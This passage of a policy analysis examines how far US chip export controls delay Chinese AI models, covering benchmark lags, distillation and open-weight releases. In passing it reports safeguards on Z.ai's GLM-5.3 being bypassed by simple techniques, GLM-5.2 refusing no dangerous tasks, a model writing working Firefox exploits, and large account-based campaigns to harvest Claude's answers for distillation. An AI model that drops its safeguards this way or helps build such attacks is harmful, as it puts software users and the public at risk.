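The opposing view is that China was already determined to make its own chips. A Chinese government plan in 2017 named hardware as a weak point in the country's AI ambitions. According to ITIF's own figures, China set up national chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The second fund was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second. If the third had also been 47 per cent larger than the one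 before it, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so at most a modest part of it looks like a response to the 2022 controls.

However, that year is not a clean dividing line. *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, traces the technology industry's concern about foreign chips to May 2019, when the US put Huawei on a trade blacklist. Only the first fund and the 2017 plan clearly predate the blacklisting. It may have encouraged much of what followed, which would support ITIF's argument, but with an earlier starting date.

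ITIF's Huawei example is weaker than it looks because many of the later Ascend chips contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. Extra demand also can't raise output while memory supply limits production. McGuire notes that China could not make enough 910Cs for its existing customers. More demand may still attract investment that raises output years later. For this reason, ITIF itself supports controls on equipment, which it says is much easier to control than chips.

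For the next few years, the controls almost certainly deprive China of more compute than they spur it to produce. If China still bought a fifth of Nvidia's output, as it did before the rules tightened, it would get about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei will make 880,000, some of which it would have made without the controls. By 2030 the two figures could be much closer. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million, while a fifth of Nvidia's projected 2028 output is about 20 million.

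Orders for Ascend chips could help settle the dispute. If controls drive demand for these chips, private companies should have ordered more of them after the US stopped H20 sales in April 2025, and fewer after it allowed sales again in July. The Chinese government complicated this test by restricting H20 imports itself. McGuire considers the restrictions a negotiating tactic, but they could also mean that the government wants domestic chips regardless of what the US allows.

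Chipmaking tools offer a cleaner comparison, because the US restricts some and not others. If Chinese manufacturers replace unrestricted foreign tools as quickly as restricted ones, the controls are probably not the main cause of the switch. Hybrid bonders, the machines that join stacked dies, are largely unrestricted, and the Dutch supplier Besi was making 45 per cent of its sales in China by the end of 2025. The Chinese toolmaker Naura still introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. This suggests that China develops substitutes even for machines it can buy, although Naura's customers may expect those machines to be restricted next.

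## How large has the lag been in practice?

Most measurements put the best Chinese AI models three to ten months behind the American frontier. They usually compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gets nearly the same lags for the period since July 2024 when it counts only Chinese open models.

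### What researchers have measured

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one capability index. On this index, the best open-weight model lagged closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day as the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better than the best open-weight model then available. This test is lenient, because an open model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of many random resamples of the data. When the open model's central score had to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

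Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and measured the lag from the first day a public closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By Raschka's measure, the company itself was therefore at most 52 days behind.

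Two studies have measured the lag in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index for cyber skills to assess GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the older GLM-5.2. That model matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

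*How far behind are open models?* sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses each threshold to when the first open model does. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* where Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, would fall on Epoch's index when the company announced it in July.

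| Measured by | Date | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Capability index, average since 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Capability index, average since January 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| | | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 |
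| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's capability index | 4–5 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3 |

### Why the results differ

The lag differs most between public and private benchmarks. It is almost twice as long on tests whose questions are secret. The makers of open models seem to tune them to public test questions more than the closed companies do. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the lag is probably even longer in real work, because the big closed companies have more business customers and get more feedback from them.

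But some of the private results probably exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions from leaking, people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, and those hosts sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests. I estimate that the true lag in general ability is around six months, between the public and private figures.

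The choice of index matters almost as much. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's main index and about five months behind on Epoch's. According to scaling01, 58 per cent of the first index consists of tests of AI agents and short programming problems, areas where Chinese developers do well. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the main index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. That ranking alone would suggest that China had practically caught up, but the same model only equalled Fable 5.1 on the index Raschka used, a separate one that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

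These lags are all measured from one public release to another, but American companies sometimes have a model long before they announce it. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Adding six weeks to a four-month lag makes it more than a third longer. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks they spend less time on safety testing, which could add another month to the lag.

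The measured lags are all estimates of how long ago the frontier had the abilities that Chinese models have today. If progress at the frontier has just sped up, China will take longer than that to reach today's frontier. Projecting the trend in Chinese models forward, scaling01 estimated that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. That now looks too slow. Within seven months of Mythos Preview's announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and Fable 5.1 scores 166 on Epoch's index, compared with scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview.

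None of these tests measures how many people or programs a country can serve with its models. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model after releasing it in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). A country could be four months behind in the quality of its best model and much further behind in how much work its models do. The gap in the amount of work matters for economic or military competition, but one copy of a good model may be enough for a cyberattack.

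### How much of the lag did the controls cause?

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if Chinese companies had been free to buy any chip. The nearest substitute is companies that trail the frontier without facing controls. Amazon can buy Nvidia's best chips, but its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out on 1 December, almost three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been. Google owns more AI compute than Chinese developers can use in total, but in July it was behind the best Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's main index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's newest model had brought it closer to the frontier than at any time since February, though still short of the top.

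So a lag of several months can arise without chip controls. The comparison with Amazon is imperfect, because an American company may care less about its open-weight models than Moonshot, which publishes its best work. But Google's record makes it hard to conclude that a Chinese company five months behind must be short of chips.

Comparing the years before and after the controls doesn't show how much of the lag they caused either. *How far behind are open models?* reports that, until July 2024, Chinese open models were notably further behind the frontier than the best open models from any country. They then caught up with the other open models, even though the controls had been getting stricter. But Chinese developers had started late and worked partly with legally bought chips. Without controls, they might have caught up sooner or matched the closed models too.

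AI Frontiers compared Chinese and American benchmark scores in mid-2025, found little difference, and concluded that the chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. But a small lag can't show that, because China might have been ahead without the controls.

Money is the most obvious other cause. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese developers are short of compute because of both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025. If the two companies paid the same price for compute, Microsoft would have 4.5 times as much. At *g* = 10, that would put Alibaba eight months behind, which is longer than most of the measured lags. However, the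 spending gap is partly a result of the controls, because a company that can't buy the best chips has less to spend money on.

A shortage of researchers is a less convincing explanation. Chan notes that up to half of the researchers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference, were Chinese. Data probably matters more. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that companies with closed models could pull ahead in one area by training directly on feedback from their users. Part of the lag may also be a choice. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices than about having the most capable model.

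Chinese developers themselves blame a lack of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, suggested in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI. These statements are good evidence that the controls hurt, especially when they come from a company with enough money to buy more chips, but they don't show how many months of delay the controls caused. Companies also have a motive to blame foreign restrictions for their problems. DeepSeek could be short of chips even if, as media reports suggest, up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be sitting unused, because idle chips in badly run provincial data centres are of little use to it.

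The chip counts suggested that controls had cut China's compute by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, which means a delay of roughly two to three months at *g* = 10. If the lag is four to seven months, the controls would account for 30 to 75 per cent of it. At *g* = 3 the delay would be four to six months and could be nearly the whole lag. Two or three months is the better guess, but the estimate is uncertain enough that one month or six would not be surprising.

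### Scharre's forecast of two to three years

Scharre projected in 2024 that an actor limited to chips of 2020 quality would fall two to three years behind. For a frontier model of 2026, the projected lag was two years, even if the actor had as much money as the leader. The longest lag in the table is ten months, less than half of that two-year projection, even though Chinese companies have less money than the leader.

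The main reason is that the controls Scharre described were never put in place. Scharre projected that older chips would make computing about seven times as expensive for the restricted actor by 2026. Instead, Chinese companies bought newer chips designed to comply with the rules, smuggled in others and rented more abroad. With a shortfall of a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 rather than 7, Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress gives a delay of only four to six months.

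Algorithms have probably also improved faster than Scharre assumed. At *g* = 10, even a sevenfold shortfall would cause only a ten-month delay. Scharre's projection is therefore still a fair guide to what strict, well-enforced controls might do, if it is shortened to account for faster algorithmic progress, but it was a poor forecast of what the actual controls would do.

### What shortfall would explain the lag?

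The delay formula also works in reverse. If a follower is *t* years behind and compute is the only reason, the leader has

*k* = (*g* × *h*)ᵗ

times as much of it. The table gives the result for a follower whose own compute stays constant (*h* = 1).

| Lag | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
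| 9 months | 2.3 | 5.6 | 13 |

At *g* = 10, a follower four months behind performs as if it had a little under half of the leader's compute, a ratio of 2.2. If its compute doubles every year, the ratio is 2.7.

The gap in chips is far larger. Huawei's output in 2026 is about 4 per cent of Nvidia's, a 26-fold difference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a sevenfold difference. At *g* = 10, a sevenfold gap should produce a lag of ten months, and a 26-fold gap a lag of 17 months. According to 4o4-ai's *my bets on open models mid 2026*, Lambert was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have.

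Part of the explanation is that the lag depends on how much compute the leading developers can use to build models, and neither figure compares that. Huawei's output leaves out the foreign chips that provide two-thirds of China's usable compute. The national totals include the compute American companies use to serve customers worldwide.

But Chinese developers also get better results than their training compute would suggest. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference within the margin of error. Kimi therefore nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. At *g* = 10, a reduction that large should have taken about 13 months. Achieving it in almost six implies a *g* of well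 over 100, higher than even Scher's estimate.

Algorithms probably don't improve that fast. Epoch describes its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and Kimi may be less capable than its score suggests. Moonshot may also have saved compute by copying. Chan lists distillation, smuggled chips, overseas compute and more efficient models among the likely reasons that Chinese developers have stayed so close.

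The AI models of 2026 ran mostly on chips their developers had bought earlier, when Chinese companies could get a larger share. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so the chips China fails to get this year will soon account for most of the gap in compute between China and the United States. If China owns less than 5 per cent as much compute as the United States by the end of 2026, as King projects, the lag should start to grow.

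There is no clear sign of that yet. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag has been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Raschka's figures show it shrinking instead, with R1 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven months. If the lag keeps shrinking through 2027 despite the new limits on renting chips abroad, that would be strong evidence that compute matters less than the formula assumes.

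### Benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities

An average lag can hide large differences between abilities. DeepSeek R1 crossed several thresholds about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, but on a test of abstract puzzles it took about ten months for an open model, Kimi K2.5, to match a closed model's score. A dangerous capability is like one of those thresholds, and nobody knows in advance whether it will take four months or ten to spread.

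Cybersecurity provides the best evidence so far. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, according to Anthropic, its developer. Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag was about seven months counting from when Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests.

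Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI has independent evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. In a controlled test, the model wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users. This result is more informative than a benchmark score because an attack on real software either works or doesn't.

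AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. It has since found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The lag was four months to Kimi K3.1 Pro's release and five to the publication of its weights. Even after a sudden jump at the frontier, then, defenders had only about half a year before anyone could download a similar model.

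AISI's first simulated networks had no active defenders, and neither model completed the hardest of the new networks. How a model would do against a well-protected company or power grid is still uncertain.

Much less is known about the lag in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and cyber tasks. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks. These results make a long lag in biological knowledge unlikely, but no one has measured the lag in the ability to guide a beginner through the laboratory work.

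All of this evidence comes from models that companies chose to release or let others test. A dangerous model that a Chinese laboratory kept secret, or built for the military, would not appear in these figures. The record therefore shows that a rival state had a capability by a certain date, but the state may have had it earlier.

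## What do distillation and open-weight releases do to the delay?

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, shortens a denied actor's wait. An open-weight release ends the wait for anyone with enough chips to run the model.

### What a copy learns

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts the next word of a text and learns only which word was right. A teacher can give the student a probability for every possible next word, so the student also learns how plausible the wrong ones were. Epoch AI points out that distillation originally meant training on these probabilities. People now also use the word for training on a model's written answers, which are usually all that developers copying a closed model have.

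A few thousand answers from one model can be useful for training another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

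Student models learn more from worked solutions than from final answers, at least on easy problems. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters initially scored under 1 per cent on school-level maths problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3 per cent, while training on solutions written by American frontier companies' models raised it to between 52 and 55 per cent. The starting score is so low that part of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. On harder competition problems, the model scored 11 per cent after training on final answers and only 12 to 16 per cent after training on full solutions.

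### How much compute does copying save?

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026), a study by the computer maker Lenovo, estimates that distillation cut the compute needed to produce an 8-billion-parameter model by a factor of more than 2,000. By its estimate, Alibaba used 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.3 million H100-hours, to train Qwen3-8B, a model of that size. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into a model of the same size took about 620 H100-hours, or just over three days on a machine with eight H100s.

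But the student in that comparison was built on Qwen3-8B, so Alibaba had already done nearly all of the training, and distillation added 0.05 per cent to the total. As a last step, distillation can produce a large gain for little extra training. It raised a Llama model of similar size from 10 to 50 per cent on a competition maths test. An actor without a base model still has to train or download one.

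*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the largest controlled study of distillation. The researchers trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and measured how well the students predicted text. Distillation beat ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. A better teacher sometimes produced a worse student, because the student could not learn to match it.

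Distillation therefore partly replaces compute for a developer that is short of it, and helps less as the developer gets more compute. The experiments' results may not hold exactly at the 2026 frontier, because the models were small and the students were trained on the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders usually can't see.

Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces compute needs several-fold is meant to cover a broad range of abilities. The reduction varies enormously between individual tests. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the resulting models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH, a set of competition problems. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only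 one of the techniques used.

Copies also lose some abilities faster than others as they get smaller. Epoch AI gives these scores for R1 and four of its students:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
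| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it loses most of R1's margin over the 25 per cent that guessing among four options would get.

Epoch AI expects much bigger savings for a developer that wants only one narrow ability. A dangerous capability might be that narrow, or it might need the broad knowledge that small copies lack. If the teacher model refuses dangerous requests, the student can't learn dangerous answers from it, although general skills such as programming still transfer.

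A student model may not be able to overtake its teacher either. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), summarising earlier research, describes the teacher's performance as a ceiling, though Busbridge and colleagues saw some students beat their teachers. A follower can also improve a copy through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error and also takes compute. Epoch AI thinks the follower probably has to do this training itself to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

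### Distillation can shorten the lag without shortening the delay

Suppose distillation cuts the compute needed threefold and *g* is 3. For a rich developer that would have had just enough compute without controls, a tenfold cut in its compute then causes a delay of 13 months instead of the 25 calculated earlier.

The result is different for a poorer company that would have only a hundredth of the compute it needs even without controls. Without distillation, it would wait 4.2 years if there were no controls and 6.3 years if controls cut its compute tenfold. With distillation, the waits are 3.2 and 5.3 years. The company gets the capability a year sooner either way, but controls still delay it by 2.1 years.

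This assumes that the company would distil even if it could buy all the chips it could afford. If it distils only because controls have left it short of chips, the comparison should be between 5.3 years with controls and 4.2 years without, which reduces the delay to 1.1 years. Chinese developers are probably somewhere between these two cases. American companies with plenty of chips distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the technique would be common even without controls, but a shortage of compute makes copying a rival's model more attractive.

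Followers cannot copy a model until they have access to it. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and during that time outsiders had none of its answers to train on. Once a model is on sale, followers act quickly. Anthropic reports that when it released a new Claude model, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A follower then needs perhaps three months for a full training run, or less if it only has to post-train an existing model.

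A leading company could therefore stop others from distilling its best model by using it only internally or selling it only to trusted customers. The company would lose revenue, but the actor denied chips would again face its full compute shortfall.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February OpenAI told the US House committee on China, in a memo described by Taipei Times (2026), that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' capabilities. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June, which Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes. The alleged Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000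 more accounts.

The last column of the table assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 290 billion |

For comparison, DeepSeek needed around 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the Qwen models. The MiniMax and Alibaba totals are large enough to make a real difference to a model's post-training if the companies trained on most of what they collected, but they may not have. US agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude's coding tool for its own software development, which can produce many exchanges too.

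All the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, repeats the figures but labels them allegations that nobody has independently verified.

Anthropic argues that these campaigns strengthen the case for chip controls, because copying at this scale takes advanced chips. The calculation only partly supports this. Training a student with 32 billion active parameters on 130 billion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than half a per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for training Kimi K2.5. A thousand H100s could do it in 18 hours at the efficiency Wani and colleagues assume, and Anthropic's own chips generated the answers. But chip controls do restrict pretraining the base model and the reinforcement learning that follows, so a developer with very few chips could not turn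 the same answers into a frontier model.

### Is distillation the main reason China has kept up?

In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

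The agencies' evidence has at least one problem. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but the original R1 came out about seven months before GPT-5, so it cannot have been trained on GPT-5's outputs. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Benchmark trends don't settle the dispute. Using Epoch AI's capability index, SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The gap therefore grew while, according to the agencies, the campaigns were well under way, though it might have grown more without distillation. SCSP also warns that convergence on benchmarks does not show what caused it.

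A better test of distillation's importance is what happens when American companies block it. Their safeguards delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5, but the company hoped to finish it only about a month late, according to The Business Times. If the safeguards delayed the model no longer than that, distillation was useful to Z.ai but hardly central to its work. But GLM-5.5 is a single model, and the estimate comes from one unnamed person. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 during the delay and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

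### What governments have done about it

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum telling federal departments to share intelligence with AI developers and help them improve their defences. The Next Web notes that the memorandum was not an executive order or a binding regulation and carried no sanctions, and Defense One (2026) reports that it named no companies. Kratsios wrote only that the copies "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International.

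The September advisory named companies and recommended that American developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, calls for policy to address the copiers' access to advanced chips as well.

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about Chinese progress, especially Chinese open-source models.

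Distillation itself is legal, and American companies object to breaches of their terms of use. Copying also has economic benefits. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a market in which a small firm copies a large one's model and sells the copy for less. The large firm can lose customers, but users can end up with better models to choose from.

### What an open-weight release changes

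Someone who downloads a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.4, takes up about 750 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. Eight H200s, which rent for about $23,000 a month, have enough memory for that. A model with 3 trillion parameters, the reported size of GLM-5.5, would fit on 24 H200s, which rent for about $70,000 a month. For comparison, Wani and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used 28 million H100-hours to train GPT-4o, which would cost about $110 million at $4 per H100-hour.

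An open release also makes distillation much easier. In the 620-hour project described above, DeepSeek owned the teacher, but it could build the student on Alibaba's Qwen model only because Alibaba had published the weights. DeepSeek has since published R1, so anyone else can now distill it too. A developer can't block a copier's account or hide the teacher's output probabilities when the teacher runs on the copier's own machine.

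An open-weight release can greatly shorten a delay. Suppose that, without controls, a well-funded organisation would have enough compute to train a dangerous model as soon as the leader did, and that controls cut its compute 27-fold. At *g* = 3, with no growth in the organisation's compute, the formula gives a delay of ln 27 / ln 3, or exactly three years. But if another developer releases an equally capable model after six months, the organisation can download it, and the delay is six months.

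Stricter controls on the organisation would not delay it further. Cutting its compute 729-fold would raise the delay in the formula to six years, but the organisation would still have the model after six months.

The small criminal group in the first section's example would have to wait eight years to train the model itself. If any developer releases the weights of such a model sooner, the group can use it immediately, so chip controls delay the group only if they postpone the first such release.

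The next table illustrates this, assuming that a developer in the denied state would publish its model four months after the leader reached the capability, and that controls hold it back by two months.

| Who releases a capable model | Group's wait without controls | Group's wait with controls | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 years | 8 years | none |
| The denied state's developer only | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
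| Also a developer elsewhere, after 5 months | 4 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| Also a developer elsewhere, after 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | none |

The two-month figure is close to the earlier best guess of how long existing controls delay Chinese developers. So existing controls probably keep dangerous models from small groups for a couple of months at most, and only because the best open-weight models come from China. The measured lags of four to seven months in cybersecurity are the total time a small group waits, and it would have waited most of that time without the controls.

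An open-weight release matters less if the goal is to keep a rival state behind the frontier. The rival gets one model, which soon falls behind, and it still lacks the chips to train the next one or to run very many copies. Stealing a closed model's weights would have the same effect, but only for the thief.

### The case for and against withholding models

Mark Zuckerberg made a well-known case for openness in a 2024 essay, when Meta was publishing its best models. Epoch AI summarises the main arguments: users can keep their data private, many people can examine a model for faults, and a wide community can improve it. Busbridge and colleagues expect powerful small models to let more people study what AI can do, but warn that such models make it cheaper to produce targeted misinformation.

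The argument for withholding a model's weights is that releasing them would end the delay. Ben Cottier, an AI researcher, studied how models like GPT-3 spread and concluded that developers can significantly limit that spread if training is expensive and they do not release the weights. If either condition fails, they have to rely more on keeping their methods secret. Cottier thinks this helps explain why OpenAI was more successful at holding back GPT-3 than GPT-2, an earlier model that was cheaper to train. A company can also improve the safeguards on a closed model later or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

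But training gets cheaper over time. At *g* = 10, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $1 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. Withholding a model therefore gains time only until someone willing to publish an equivalent can afford to train it.

The most serious objection to restricting releases is that someone anywhere in the world could publish the weights. If the United States had banned its companies from publishing weights in 2026, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was well ahead of the best American open-weight model. The ban would have given up the benefits of American open models without delaying when a criminal group could get a model that good.

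The delay gained when one developer holds back depends on how soon the next would publish. Suppose that three developers will reach a dangerous capability 4, 6 and 15 months after the leader, and that each would publish immediately. If only the first of the three holds back, publication is delayed by two months. If only the second does, there is no delay, because the first has already published. If both do, the delay is eleven months. Restraint therefore works best soon after a capability appears, while few developers have it, and it has to include every developer close behind the leader.

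Chip controls can make such restraint more valuable by delaying the third developer from, say, month 15 to month 20. Without restraint, the controls make no difference in this example, because the first developer has already published in month 4. The Fudan commentary suggests that some people in China would see a request to stop publishing as another attempt to contain Chinese technology, which would make it harder to persuade the developers that matter most to hold back.

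Companies change their minds about openness for their own reasons. Baidu was committed to closed models until DeepSeek's success with R1 persuaded it to publish one. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. Meta moved away from open releases, then said it would eventually offer open versions of its next models. A government can't count on any particular company to keep publishing or to stop, and a dangerous model becomes available to everyone if even one company publishes it.

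## Which dangerous capabilities need too little compute to control?

Chip controls can't stop some dangerous capabilities, even if no company ever publishes a model. Models that clone voices, generate fake images or recognize targets take so few chips to train that no authority is likely to notice. A general model that can hack or give advice on pathogens may take thousands of chips to train but only a few to run, so controls can delay its training but do little afterwards. Mass surveillance and large teams of AI agents need many chips running all the time, so a shortage still limits them.

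### What makes a threshold enforceable

An authority can find AI chips by looking for large clusters, tracking electricity use, checking sales records and inspecting sites. All of these get harder as clusters get smaller. Sixteen H100s draw only 20 kilowatts, about as much as two or three home car chargers, whereas a cluster of 100,000 needs a large grid connection. Buying 100,000 chips also means spending billions of dollars with one of a handful of suppliers, but someone who wants sixteen can buy them through several dealers.

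When a capability needs fewer chips, there are also many more places to watch. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could form at most 200 clusters of 100,000 chips, but up to 1.25 million clusters of 16.

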